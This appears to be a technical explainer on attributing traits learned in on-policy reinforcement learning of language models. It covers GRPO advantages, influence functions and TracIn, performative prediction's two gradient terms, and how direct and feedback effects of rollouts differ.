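# Direct data effects and feedback-loop effects in attributing traits learned by reinforcement learning

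## How on-policy training makes its own data, and why that complicates credit

In reinforcement learning, a model generates outputs, a scoring rule gives each one a number called the reward, and an update changes the model's parameters to make high-reward outputs more likely. Developers of language models use reinforcement learning after pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict existing text. During reinforcement learning, the model learns from text it writes itself, and that text changes slightly after every update.

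Data attribution estimates how much each piece of training data contributed to the finished model. Researchers built its main methods for fixed datasets, so they fit on-policy reinforcement learning badly, because the model generates its own training data as it learns. Suppose a model picks up a habit during this training, such as a turn of phrase or a way of checking its arithmetic. One can credit the outputs that showed the habit and earned high rewards, or the earlier changes to the model that led it to produce those outputs. This causal link makes the two contributions hard to separate.

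### Once round the loop

A round of training starts with prompts, such as mathematics problems with known answers. The current model writes several responses to each prompt, and a program or a second model scores them. Each scored response is called a rollout. In tasks with many actions, a rollout is the whole trajectory. The policy is the model viewed as a probability distribution over responses. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure as shifting probability within the distribution that pretraining produced.

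*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports the size of the training run for DeepSeek's model R1-Zero. Each update used 32 questions with 16 responses apiece, or 512 rollouts, and fixed rules checked each response's final answer and format. The run lasted 10,400 updates, during which the model generated all of its roughly 5.3 million rollouts.

A raw reward is of little use on its own. If all 16 responses to an easy question are right, their rewards give no reason to prefer one response to another. DeepSeek therefore converted rewards into advantages. An advantage is a reward minus a reference value, the baseline. In DeepSeek's method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the baseline is the average reward among responses to the same question, and a division by the group's standard deviation sets the scale:

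Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r₁₆)) / std(r₁, …, r₁₆)

If one response in a group of 16 is right and gets a reward of 1, and the others get 0, the right one has an advantage of about +3.87 and each wrong one about −0.26. The update raises the probability of responses with positive advantages. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (Tian, Xie and Wei, 2026) explains that a negative advantage means the response scored worse than others in its group, and the update lowers the probability of its tokens (the word fragments a model writes one at a time).

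The updated model then generates the next batch. Training is on-policy when each batch comes from the current version of the model or a very recent one. Tian and colleagues measure this by counting the updates between one generation phase and the next. Strict on-policy training has one, and a typical setting is four. DeepSeek's run had 16 because it generated 8,192 rollouts at a time, and about 650 successive versions of the model generated its data. Tian and colleagues went as far as 1,024 updates per phase, with only four generation phases in the whole run, so an early update could affect later data at only three points.

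The loop can make a rare behaviour common. If responses with some feature tend to score above their group's average, the update makes the feature more likely, so the next batch contains more of it and more rollouts reinforce it. Starting frequencies alone do not determine which behaviour becomes dominant. *Echo Chamber* (2025) used small models, of 150 million parameters, whose pretraining data included two styles of mathematical solution. In one case, the style that was less frequent at the start made up most of the outputs within the first pass over the training prompts. A model with a different pretraining mix began with similar proportions but switched almost entirely to the other style, and its accuracy fell.

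A behaviour's starting rate matters when the reward is all or nothing, because a behaviour that never appears in a batch cannot be rewarded. Clay and colleagues rewarded models for producing a specific film quotation in full. A model that initially produced it about 3.5% of the time showed no progress for 40 steps and then learned it, while another that started at about 0.5% never did. The two models also differed in size and generation, so comparing them does not show what starting rate is needed. A cleaner comparison used prior fine-tuning to change the starting rate. Models fine-tuned to produce the quotation learned quickly, and models trained away from it failed. When near misses earned partial credit, though, reinforcement learning could teach behaviours that the starting model almost never showed.

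### A trait as a number

Attributing a habit to data requires measuring the habit as a number. Here, a trait is a quantity f(θ) measured on a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model with parameters θ. The obvious choice is the share of responses that show the habit, measured on a fixed set of prompts. Other choices suit other purposes. *A Snapshot of Influence* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses the log-probability of a given action in a given situation, and also an estimate of how much reward the policy would collect.

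The conclusion can depend on the choice of f. DeepSeek tracked ten words that signal second thoughts, including "wait", "mistake" and "verify", and found that their count rose five- to sevenfold over R1-Zero's training. Responses also grew much longer, so a count per response and a rate per thousand words would measure different traits. The word "wait" was nearly absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. DeepSeek doubled the maximum response length at about step 8,200, which may be related to the spike.

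*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) tested the base model DeepSeek started from on 500 mathematics questions, before any reinforcement learning, and found that its responses already contained a fair amount of this kind of self-reflection. The first training batches therefore contained reflection that could be reinforced.

### Attribution on a fixed dataset

The most literal way to measure an example's contribution is leave-one-out retraining: delete the example, train again on the rest, and compare f on the two resulting models. For a large model and many examples the cost is prohibitive. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought in a cheaper estimate from statistics. Instead of deleting an example z, they vary its weight in the training loss by an infinitesimal amount and compute how the best-fitting parameters θ respond. Removing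 one of n examples amounts to lowering its weight by 1/n, which gives

f(θ without z) − f(θ) ≈ (1/n) ∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

Here ∇L(z, θ) is the gradient of the loss on z, the direction in which that loss rises fastest. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss; its inverse accounts for how sharply the average loss curves in each direction. The influence function is a first-order estimate of the effect of leave-one-out retraining. Its derivation assumes that training has reached the minimum of a smooth, strictly convex loss, an assumption that large neural networks do not satisfy. Koh and Liang found that the estimate closely matched actual retraining on a simple digit classifier that did satisfy it.

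TracIn, the method of Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, works more like a ledger. It follows the run as it happened and books each change in the measured quantity to the example in use at that step. In the ideal version, with one example per step, the entries add up exactly to the total change between the start and the end of training. The practical version replaces each entry by a first-order estimate. For a trait f and a gradient step of size ηₜ on the loss ℓ, with the sign set so that a positive score means the example raised the trait:

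TracIn(z) = − Σ ηₜ ∇f(θₜ) · ∇ℓ(θₜ, z), summed over the steps t that used z

Each term is an inner product of two gradients. It is large when the step that lowers the loss on z also moves the trait. On a small digit classifier, Garima and colleagues found a correlation of 0.978 between the estimated and actual changes in test loss per step.

Methods that add up each example's effect during training, such as TracIn, can disagree with deletion tests such as leave-one-out, most plainly when the data contain near copies. Leave-one-out gives every copy a score close to zero, because deleting one changes almost nothing while the others remain. TracIn gives each copy a share of the credit. Garima and colleagues count this as an advantage of TracIn, which seems right if the aim is to explain what happened in the run. Someone who wants to know whether removing a particular example would have helped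 may prefer the leave-one-out score.

All three methods assume that altering one training point does not change the future training data, a premise Rege (2026) states in *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning*. Leave-one-out and the influence function include this premise in their definitions. TracIn's sums describe training steps that actually happened, so they remain valid as a record wherever the data came from. The premise matters for TracIn when a reader takes a score to mean what would have happened without the example. The premise is trivially true for a fixed collection of photographs, because deleting one does not change the others.

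### Where the premise fails

Deleting one rollout from update 100 of an on-policy run slightly changes the parameters after that update, so the model writes somewhat different responses in the next generation phase. Those responses earn different rewards and cause different updates, so the original and modified runs diverge in their data as well as their parameters. Under GRPO, the deletion can also change the advantages of other rollouts in the same batch. If the deleted rollout is the single right answer in the group of 16 above, the remaining 15 have identical rewards, so their advantages all become zero.

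Rege illustrates the problem with a learner that chooses between two options, observes a reward, updates, and chooses again. To measure what the first experience contributed, one can reduce its weight and either keep the recorded second choice or let the altered learner make that choice again. The two procedures give the same result on a fixed dataset but may differ here. Rege also argues that credit should go to an occurrence, meaning one piece of data at one point in the run, because the same text at update 10 and at update 5,000 acts on a different learner and is followed by different training.

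Hu and colleagues call the pattern a circular dependency between data and model, and warn that scores which ignore it may have errors that compound exponentially over rounds. The effect of this dependency is hard to compute because the model generates data by random sampling, which can't simply be differentiated through. Their solution is a local attribution score, which measures each record's effect only on the updates within a single round, where the batch is fixed once the model has generated it.

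### A habit that starts in one rollout in a hundred

Suppose a habit appears in 1 rollout in 100 at the start of a run and in half of them later. In batches of DeepSeek's size, that is about five rollouts per update at first and 256 later. Thousands of late rollouts show the habit, and the many with positive advantages each make it a little more likely. But there are so many of these rollouts only because earlier updates had made the habit common.

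One answer is that the late rollouts deserve the credit, because they supplied the gradients. A TracIn-style tally would support this. Of the 49-percentage-point rise, 40 points came between 10% and 50%, when the habit was already at least ten times as frequent as at the start. If those rollouts had been removed from the batches, the habit should have ended up much rarer.

The other answer is to credit the earlier shift, because the number of late rollouts with the habit is itself a result of training. Without the first increase, later batches would have contained only a handful of them. No single late rollout made much difference, since thousands of near copies would have had the same effect, whereas each of the first five was a fifth of the evidence in its batch. One can reply that the early shift alone would have left the habit at a few per cent. The same reasoning also moves the credit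 further back, because earlier rollouts produced the early shift and the starting model produced those rollouts.

Real habits pose the same problem, with more complications. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models began mentioning goblins and gremlins. Investigators found that a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality favoured outputs with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets they audited. OpenAI describes a feedback loop in which the rewarded habit appears more often in rollouts, some of which then become examples for supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns to imitate given responses. The loop therefore involves supervised fine-tuning as well as on-policy sampling. The company both removed the reward signal and filtered creature words from the training data, so the separate effect of each remedy can't be measured from this episode.

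### Direct, total and feedback effects

The disagreement is easier to handle if we specify what happens to later data after an intervention on a rollout, such as deleting it. The direct effect of a rollout is the change it makes to the final trait when all later batches stay as recorded. An experimenter measures it by replay, which means intervening on the rollout and then repeating the rest of training on the stored batches. Even with the later batches fixed, the rollout can affect many later updates, because an altered model responds differently to the same data.

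The total effect of a rollout is the change it causes when the altered model generates its own later batches. Measuring it requires re-running training from the point of intervention with fresh sampling. The feedback effect is the part of the total effect that comes through changes in later data, and it equals the total effect minus the direct effect. In performative prediction, a theory of models that change the data they later encounter, the gradient has two terms that match the direct and feedback effects.

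*RL-IF* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) makes nearly the same distinction, calling the two effects the optimization effect and the sampling effect, and defines a leave-one-out measure for reinforcement learning that includes the changes in later sampling. It adds that the two effects are generally entangled. A changed batch acts through updates to a model that has itself already changed, so the feedback effect is a difference between two measurements and can't be observed separately.

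Under these definitions, an early rollout could have a small direct effect on the habit in the example and a large feedback effect, or its feedback effect could be slight. Two re-runs from the same checkpoint differ even when nobody intervenes, because the model samples its responses at random. The total effect of a rollout is therefore the difference between the average result of many re-runs with the rollout and the average result of many without it.

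## The two terms of the performative gradient

Performative prediction began in supervised learning, where a model learns to predict outcomes from labelled examples. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a bank that predicts whether loan applicants will default. If the model rates an applicant as risky, the bank charges more interest, and the higher payments make default more likely. The next model then learns from defaults that the first one helped cause. The theory covers reinforcement learning as a special case, but it is easier to follow when the model only makes forecasts.

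### A distribution for every model

The theory's central object is the distribution map D(θ), which gives the probability distribution of the data that appear once a model with parameters θ is deployed. In ordinary supervised learning, D(θ) is the same for every θ. The basic theory assumes that the distribution depends only on the current model, not on earlier ones, so deploying the same model twice produces the same distribution.

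Let ℓ(z; θ) be the loss of model θ on a data point z. The performative risk is the model's average loss on the data it brings about:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ)

The parameters appear twice in this formula, once in the loss and once in the distribution. To separate the two roles, Perdomo and colleagues define a decoupled risk, which scores one model on data that another model produced. In the notation of Izzo, Ying and Zou (2021), in *How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model*, it is

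L(θ₁, θ₂) = E[ℓ(z; θ₁)], with z drawn from D(θ₂)

Here θ₁ is the model under evaluation and θ₂ is the model whose use generated the data. Setting both to θ gives the performative risk again.

A model θ is performatively stable if no other model has a lower loss on the data that θ produces, so retraining on those data returns the same model. A model is performatively optimal if it minimises L(θ, θ), where the data change along with the model. In a survey also called *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) compare stable points to echo chambers, because the data at a stable point never contradict the model, even if another model would have a lower loss on the data it would itself produce.

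### Splitting the gradient

Because θ fills both slots of L(θ, θ), the chain rule gives its gradient as a sum of two terms, one for each slot:

∇L(θ) = ∇₁L(θ) + ∇₂L(θ)

For the first term, the data distribution stays fixed while the model in the loss changes. The derivative therefore passes straight through the average:

∇₁L = E[∇ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ)

For the second term, the loss on each data point stays fixed while the distribution changes. If p(z; θ) is the probability density of D(θ), this term is the integral of ℓ(z; θ) ∇p(z; θ) over all z. Since ∇p = p ∇log p, the integral is also an average over the data:

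∇₂L = E[ℓ(z; θ) ∇log p(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ)

The factor ∇log p is the score function, which points in the direction that makes z more common. The second term weights each direction by the loss at z, so moving the parameters against this term makes high-loss data less common.

Ordinary retraining follows only the first term. In repeated risk minimisation, the developer deploys a model, collects data, finds the model with the lowest loss on those data, and deploys that one. Repeated gradient descent instead takes a single step along −∇₁L in each round. If either procedure settles at a point inside the allowed range of parameters, ∇₁L is zero there, whatever ∇₂L is. The data still respond to every new model, but retraining doesn't take that response into account when it chooses the next step.

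A seller who ignores the second term can lose revenue. *Adaptive Gradient-Based Methods for a Broader Class of Optimization Problems* (Hamaguchi, Hikima et al., 2026) describes a seller who raises prices because higher prices would bring in more money at the current sales volume. The first term includes that gain but omits the fall in sales that higher prices cause. Izzo and colleagues simulated such a seller with five goods and a price cap of 5. Repeated risk minimisation kept every price at the cap, and repeated gradient descent settled on prices that earned less than the optimum.

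### A coin that responds to its forecast

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference between stability and optimality with a biased coin. A feature X is either +1 or −1, and the chance of heads is ½ + μX + εθX. The model forecasts a chance of ½ + θX, and the loss is the squared error. The number μ is the bias that the coin has regardless of any forecast, and ε is the strength with which the forecast moves the coin. With μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.25, the decoupled risk and its two derivatives are

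L(θ₁, θ₂) = ¼ + θ₁² − 2θ₁(μ + εθ₂)

∇₁L = 2(θ − μ − εθ)

∇₂L = −2εθ

The static solution, θ = μ, would be right if the forecast had no influence. The first term is zero at the stable point, μ/(1 − ε), and the two terms cancel at the optimum, μ/(1 − 2ε).

| θ | Forecast of heads when X = +1 | Actual chance | ∇₁L | ∇₂L | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (static solution) | 70% | 75% | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0.190 |
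| 0.267 (stable point) | 76.7% | 76.7% | 0 | −0.133 | 0.179 |
| 0.4 (optimum) | 90% | 80% | +0.2 | −0.2 | 0.170 |

The forecast at the stable point is accurate. At the optimum it is overconfident by ten percentage points, but the overconfidence makes the coin more lopsided and so easier to predict, which lowers the loss by more than the error raises it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish learning, which lowers the loss by fitting the existing data better, from steering, which lowers it by making the data easier to predict. Moving from the stable point to the optimum worsens the fit, raising the loss on the existing data from 0.179 to 0.197. Steering then lowers the loss to 0.170 once the coin has responded.

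Exact retraining fits the coin's current bias, so each new model is

θ′ = μ + εθ

Starting from 0.2, the next three models are 0.25, 0.2625 and 0.2656, and the sequence approaches 0.267. If someone adds 0.1 to θ in one round and retraining then continues as usual, the next model is off by 0.025, the one after by 0.00625, and the one after that by about 0.0016. The effect shrinks by a factor of ε each round. Exact retraining discards the old parameters, so the change to θ can affect later models only through the data. If the later data had stayed as recorded, the next model would have been the same as without the change.

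A lasting change in μ builds up instead. If μ rises permanently by 0.03, the stable point rises by 0.04, because the formula μ/(1 − ε) multiplies every change in μ by 1/(1 − ε), or 1.333. That multiplier is a sum with one entry per round:

1/(1 − ε) = 1 + ε + ε² + ε³ + …

The leading 1 is the direct part, the change that would follow if μ rose while the coin's response to the forecast, εθ, stayed as recorded. The remaining entries add up to ε/(1 − ε), or 0.333. They are the feedback part, in which the higher bias raises the forecast and the higher forecast raises the bias again. Feedback's share of the total is exactly ε, which is a quarter here. In a similar linear system with ε = 0.9, the multiplier would be 10 and feedback would account for nine tenths of the change.

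Unlike exact retraining, gradient training makes small adjustments to the old parameters, so a nudge can survive even if the data don't respond to it. With a step size of 0.1, each gradient step on the coin problem preserves 80% of a nudge if the data stay as recorded and 85% if they respond. After ten steps, about 11% of the nudge remains in the first case and 20% in the second. The 11% is the direct effect, and the additional 9 percentage points are the feedback effect.

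Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, proves that retraining follows the same kind of recursion whenever the average outcome is a fixed signal plus a multiple of the current forecast. Hardt also shows how to recover the strength of the feedback from two rounds of retraining, by dividing the second change in the model by the first. For the coin, the model moves from 0.2 to 0.25 and then to 0.2625, so the ratio is 0.0125/0.05 = 0.25, which is ε. The method can fail if the environment drifts between the two rounds, because a change in μ also alters the ratio.

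### When retraining settles, and how long a nudge lasts

For models with many parameters, Perdomo and colleagues put a limit on how strongly the data can respond. They call a distribution map ε-sensitive if, for any two models θ and θ′,

W₁(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε‖θ − θ′‖

W₁ is the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance one has to move probability to turn one distribution into the other. The theorem also requires the loss to be γ-strongly convex and β-smooth. Strong convexity means that the loss curves upwards in θ at a rate of at least γ everywhere. Smoothness means that its gradient changes by at most β times the size of any change in the data point or in the parameters.

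Let G(θ) be the model that exact retraining produces from the data of model θ. Replacing θ with θ′ shifts the data by at most ε‖θ − θ′‖, which changes the average gradient by at most β times that amount. Because the loss curves at a rate of at least γ, its minimum moves no further than the change in the gradient divided by γ. Together these steps give

‖G(θ) − G(θ′)‖ ≤ ρ‖θ − θ′‖, where ρ = εβ/γ

If ρ is below 1, or equivalently ε < γ/β, each round of retraining brings any two models closer together. Retraining then converges to a single stable point from every starting model. For the coin, β and γ are both 2, so ρ equals ε.

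The same inequality limits how long a nudge lasts, since at most ρᵏ of it remains after k rounds. With ρ = 0.25, less than a thousandth is left after five rounds. With ρ = 0.9 the nudge can take almost seven rounds to halve, and with ρ = 0.99 about 69. So if ρ is well below 1 and the run is long, an accident in an early round has almost no effect on the final model, which depends instead on lasting features of the setting, such as μ. Early accidents can matter more if the run is short or ρ is close to 1. Hardt shows that, in the linear setting, early nudges still fade even if the environment keeps changing, provided that the feedback coefficient stays below 1 by a fixed margin.

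Without these conditions, a nudge may never fade. In another example from Perdomo and colleagues, the outcome is 0 whenever the forecast is at least ½, and 1 otherwise. Exact retraining then alternates between forecasts of 0 and 1 forever. A single nudge that moves the forecast across ½ reverses the order, so every later model differs from what it would have been without the nudge.

In *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) argue that such jumps are common in practice, because doctors and schools often intervene when a risk score crosses a cutoff. They also cite a proof that when responses are smooth but strong, with ρ exceeding 1 by some margin, finding a single stable model is PPAD-hard, so probably no fast method works in general. Their algorithm avoids this problem by choosing at random among several models, and for convex losses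 it finds a stable mixture however the data respond.

Another remedy is to penalize large forecasts. In Hardt's linear setting, a penalty of strength δ divides the feedback coefficient by 1 + δ. Without the penalty, a coefficient of 1.5 would make the forecasts grow without limit, but δ = 1 reduces it to 0.75 and retraining converges. The penalty also changes where retraining settles.

The convergence theorem is a worst-case guarantee, so retraining can converge even when the theorem's condition is not met. Perdomo and colleagues simulated loan applicants who adjust their finances to suit the bank's model. Retraining converged within a few rounds for small values of ε and diverged for large ones, although only the setting of 0.01 met the condition. Large neural networks fall outside the theorem because their losses are not strongly convex in the parameters. *Dissecting Performative Prediction*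 (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026) describes a version for data that respond to a model's outputs. This version requires convexity only in those outputs, which neural networks satisfy much more easily. Even so, ρ is more useful as a guide to what makes a nudge last than as a number one could expect to calculate for a large model.

### Estimating the second term when the map is unknown

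To follow the full gradient, a developer needs ∇₂L, which depends on how the data would change under a slightly different model. A bank, for example, sees only applicants who responded to models it has used, so it has samples from D(θ) at a few values of θ and no formula for how D(θ) changes with θ.

Kehrenberg and colleagues classify methods by the access they require to the map. Some methods treat the performative risk as a black box, trying slightly different models and comparing the resulting losses. Others fit a mathematical model of the map and differentiate that model. More data reduces the fitted map's statistical error but not the error from misspecification, which occurs when the true map lies outside the family that the developer assumed.

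The method of Izzo and colleagues, performative gradient descent (PerfGD), assumes that the density has a known form p(z; f(θ)) with an unknown dependence on the model. For example, the data might follow a bell curve whose mean f(θ) shifts with θ in some unknown way. After each deployment, PerfGD estimates f from the new sample. It then compares the estimates from recent deployments to work out how f changes with θ, and puts the result into the score-function formula:

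∇₂L = E[ℓ(z; θ) (df/dθ)ᵀ ∂log p(z; w)/∂w], evaluated at w = f(θ)

In a simulated spam filter, PerfGD reached a loss about 9% lower than repeated gradient descent did. In a regression problem where the stable point was far from the optimum, it cut the loss by more than a factor of ten. Both simulations used data from the family that the method assumes, so they don't test misspecification. PerfGD also needs at least as many past deployments as the model has parameters. If recent updates all went in similar directions, they provide little information about how the data would respond to a move in a different direction.

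Hamaguchi and colleagues remove this reliance on past updates by deploying altered models on purpose. Their method deploys two models for each parameter, one with a slightly higher value and one with a slightly lower value, and measures how the resulting data differ. It also subtracts the average loss from each loss in the score-function formula. Because the score function averages to zero, this leaves the expected value unchanged, and it can make the estimate less noisy. Their convergence proof covers many more kinds of data than the guarantees for PerfGD, which mainly concern one-dimensional bell curves. Each update requires 2n + 1 deployments for a model with n parameters, which is 11 for a seller with five prices and more than two billion for a model with a billion parameters.

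Estimating the map requires data collected under different models. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that if a single model made all the recorded predictions, the effect of a prediction can't be separated from the effect of the features behind it. For example, someone who has watched the coin only at the stable point knows that μ + εθ is 0.267. This observation fits a coin with μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.25, but it also fits a coin with μ = 0.267 and ε = 0, which the forecast doesn't affect.

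## Applying the two terms to policy-gradient training

Perdomo and colleagues treat reinforcement learning as a case of performative prediction in which the policy is the model and D(θ) is the distribution of trajectories it produces. For a language model, a data point is a response y to some prompt, and D(θ) consists of the probabilities π_θ(y) that the model assigns to responses. Unlike the bank with its loan applicants, a developer can compute the probability of any response, and the gradient of that probability, directly from the network, and so can estimate the second term of the gradient without extra deployments.

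### The fixed-distribution term is zero

The aim of training is a high expected reward, J(θ) = E[r(y)] with y drawn from π_θ. To turn J into a performative risk, let the loss on a response be its negative reward. The decoupled risk is then

L(θ₁, θ₂) = −E[r(y)], with y drawn from π_θ₂

The evaluated model θ₁ does not appear on the right-hand side. Once a response exists, its reward depends on the text and the grader and no longer on the parameters. OpenAI's *Part 3*, a chapter of the company's Spinning Up course, uses the same fact to derive the policy gradient: the environment does not depend on the policy's parameters, so the gradients of its functions are zero. The two terms are therefore

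∇₁L = 0

∇₂L = −E[r(y) ∇log π_θ(y)]

The second line is the ordinary policy gradient with its sign reversed. It consists entirely of the induced-shift term, so in Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's terms, the objective involves only steering and no learning. In the biased-coin example, the forecaster could lower the loss by fitting the existing tosses better, but no change to a language model's parameters raises the reward of a response it has already written. Repeated gradient descent on this loss would therefore never change the parameters. Every policy would also count as performatively stable, because all models have the same loss on a given set of responses.

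### A KL penalty has no direct term either

Many training runs include a penalty that does depend on the parameters. Developers often subtract a multiple β of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from a reference model, usually the one that training started from:

KL(π_θ, π_ref) = E[log(π_θ(y) / π_ref(y))], with y drawn from π_θ

Here θ determines both which responses appear and the size of the penalty on each. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, split the gradient accordingly. The direct term keeps the responses fixed and differentiates the log-ratio. Since π_ref is constant, this leaves the average of the score function, and *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) spells out why that average is zero:

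E[∇log π_θ(y)] = Σ π_θ(y) ∇log π_θ(y) = Σ ∇π_θ(y) = ∇1 = 0

Probabilities add up to one, so the gains and losses in log-probability from a small update cancel when weighted by probability. Suppose 10% of responses show a habit and a small update raises the share to 10.1%. The log-probability of showing the habit rises by about 0.01, and the log-probability of not showing it falls by about 0.0011. Weighted by 10% and 90%, these changes cancel.

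The whole gradient of the KL penalty is therefore also a shift term. The penalty makes responses rarer when the policy gives them a much higher probability than the reference model does.

Some training code has differentiated the log-ratio on a batch and used the result as the gradient of the penalty. That computes only the direct term, which adds noise that averages zero. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, expected such runs to behave as if there were no penalty. They tried four penalty strengths from 0.05 to 1, and training became unstable at two of them for Qwen2.5-7B and at three for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Runs that subtracted the log-ratio from the reward, which gives the shift term, were stable.

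The zero is also specific to one way of writing the penalty. GRPO uses a different formula for each response:

log(π_θ(y) / π_ref(y)) + π_ref(y) / π_θ(y) − 1

The added part averages to zero, so the expected penalty is the same. But the added part's gradient with the responses held fixed does not average to zero. Tang and Munos show that this average equals the gradient of KL(π_ref, π_θ), the divergence with the two models swapped. Multiplying the added part by any number λ still leaves the expected penalty unchanged but multiplies the direct term by λ. The same expected penalty can therefore have a direct term of zero or of almost any size, because the shift term offsets the change.

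Expected reward has the same ambiguity. Suppose a developer multiplies each reward by π_θ₁(y)/π_θ₂(y) to correct for sampling the response from θ₂ rather than θ₁. The average is then J(θ₁) for any θ₂ that gives every response some probability, so the first term is the entire policy gradient and the second is zero. Schulman, Heess and colleagues (2015) note more generally in *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* that one can sometimes move θ from the distribution into the quantity being averaged, or back.

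### Why this split cannot assign credit

A rollout in the last batch of a run has no feedback effect, because no data come after it, so any effect it has on the final trait is direct. The split of the objective still puts that rollout's whole contribution to the gradient in the shift term, just as it does for a rollout in the first batch, which thousands of later batches follow. The zero direct term therefore does not prove that everything a model learns from reinforcement learning comes from feedback.

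The mismatch arises because "shift" refers to different data in the two cases. In the gradient of J, it means that the updated policy would write different responses if sampled. A feedback effect requires the model to write those responses during training and later updates to use them. The gradient of J at a given step depends only on the current policy, not on how it came about, so it can't separate the credit due to late rollouts from the credit due to the earlier changes that made them common.

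### What the training code differentiates

Because gradients cannot pass through the random sampling of responses, training code samples a batch and treats it as fixed. In OpenAI's example, the program runs the current policy, stores the actions and their returns, and computes a "loss" equal to the negative average of each action's log-probability times its return. Schulman and colleagues call such a function a surrogate loss. The sampled rewards are constants in this function, and differentiating it once gives an unbiased estimate of the true gradient.

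With advantages as the weights, and a large enough batch to ignore sampling noise, the surrogate loss is

S(ϑ, φ) = −E[A(y) log π_ϑ(y)], with y drawn from π_φ

Here φ stands for the parameters of the policy that sampled the batch, and ϑ for the parameters that the optimiser is changing. When the two are equal, the gradient of S with respect to ϑ is −∇J. The shift term of the objective is now part of the surrogate's gradient with respect to its first argument, ϑ. On-policy training is therefore repeated gradient descent on S rather than on the negative reward.

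However, S is a poor measure of performance. OpenAI warns that after the first step on a batch, a falling surrogate loss no longer implies a rising reward, and that driving it down usually ruins the policy. For example, as the probability of a response with a negative advantage approaches zero, the response's contribution to S falls without limit, whatever the policy generates instead.

### The update map

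For attribution, the useful object is the rule that turns one set of parameters into the next. A gradient step of size η on the surrogate gives

F(ϑ, φ) = ϑ + η E[A(y) ∇log π_ϑ(y)], with y drawn from π_φ

Liu and colleagues define an update operator of this kind for reinforcement learning, with β in place of φ. In strict on-policy training the next parameters are F(θ, θ). If an intervention has nudged θ by a small amount δ, the result of the next update changes by approximately

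(∂F/∂ϑ) δ + (∂F/∂φ) δ

If each response keeps its advantage, the two derivatives are

∂F/∂ϑ = I + η E[A(y) ∇²log π_θ(y)]

∂F/∂φ = η E[A(y) ∇log π_θ(y) ∇log π_θ(y)ᵀ]

The identity matrix I in the first derivative carries the nudge δ forward unchanged. The rest of that derivative accounts for how the same responses update a nudged model differently, because the gradient of each log-probability is slightly different at the new parameters. In the second derivative, the product of ∇log π_θ(y) and δ is the proportional change in how often the policy produces y. Each response's contribution to the update is therefore weighted by how much more or less common the nudge has made that response.

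For example, suppose a nudge raises a habit from 1% to 2% of responses, and a batch contains 512 rollouts. If the nudged model trains on the recorded batch, it learns from the same five or so rollouts that show the habit. If it generates its own batch, about ten rollouts show the habit, which then gets roughly twice as much reinforcement if the advantages stay the same.

The two arguments also change at different times in real training systems. DeepSeek's run made 16 updates on each set of rollouts, so φ stayed fixed during those updates while ϑ changed at every one. Liu and colleagues note that a rollout has no sampling effect for the rest of its own round, because the batch has already been generated. The effect begins when the changed model next generates data.

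A program that stores only the surrogate loss can't recover both derivatives. *DiCE* (2018) observes that treating the sampled rewards as constants removes their dependence on θ. The first gradient is still correct, but differentiating the update itself on the stored batch gives ∂F/∂ϑ and omits ∂F/∂φ.

Researchers in meta-reinforcement learning met this problem earlier. They look for a starting policy that performs well after one update on a new task, so they need the derivative of the updated policy's reward with respect to the parameters before the update. *MAME* (2019) describes the two terms of this derivative. The first follows the starting parameters through the update, and the second makes the starting policy more likely to produce trajectories that lead to a good update. MAML uses only the first term. A later method, ProMP, restored the second using DiCE, but *MAME* reports that the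 DiCE gradients still have high variance. Attribution by differentiating through recorded batches also omits the second term, and estimates that restore it would likely be similarly noisy.

### Three places to split

A direct part and an indirect part can thus mean different things, depending on where one makes the split.

| Where | Direct part | Indirect part |
|---|---|---|
| The objective, J(θ) | Change in the rewards of fixed responses, which is zero | Change in which responses the policy writes, which is the whole policy gradient |
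| One update, F(ϑ, φ) | A nudged model trains on the recorded batch | The batch changes because a nudged policy writes it |
| A whole run | Change in the final trait under replay | Additional change when the model writes its own later batches |

Only the whole-run split gives the direct and feedback effects of a rollout on the final trait. A run applies F repeatedly, so one can calculate those effects from the splits of its individual updates. Replay holds φ at its recorded value in every later update, while a re-run lets φ change. The size of ∂F/∂φ at one step does not determine the size of the feedback effect, because later updates may amplify a small change in the data or erase it.

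### When the environment itself responds

The term "performative reinforcement learning" refers to a different problem from the one discussed here, although the name seems to fit both. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) studies environments whose rules change in response to the policy. Deploying policy π produces an environment M(π) with its own rewards and transition probabilities. For instance, a recommender system can change who uses a platform and how they behave there, and pedestrians may act differently around self-driving cars.

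Their simplest example has two actions, a and b. The policy chooses a with probability θ, and the rewards are ½ − εθ for a and ½ + εθ for b. Always choosing b is stable because both actions then give a reward of ½, so there is no reason to switch. Setting θ = ¼ raises the average reward to ½ + ε/8 because using a increases the reward for b. With ε = 0.2, the average is 0.525 instead of 0.5. An agent that treats the current rewards as fixed has no reason to make this change, since a gives less reward than b as soon as the agent starts using it.

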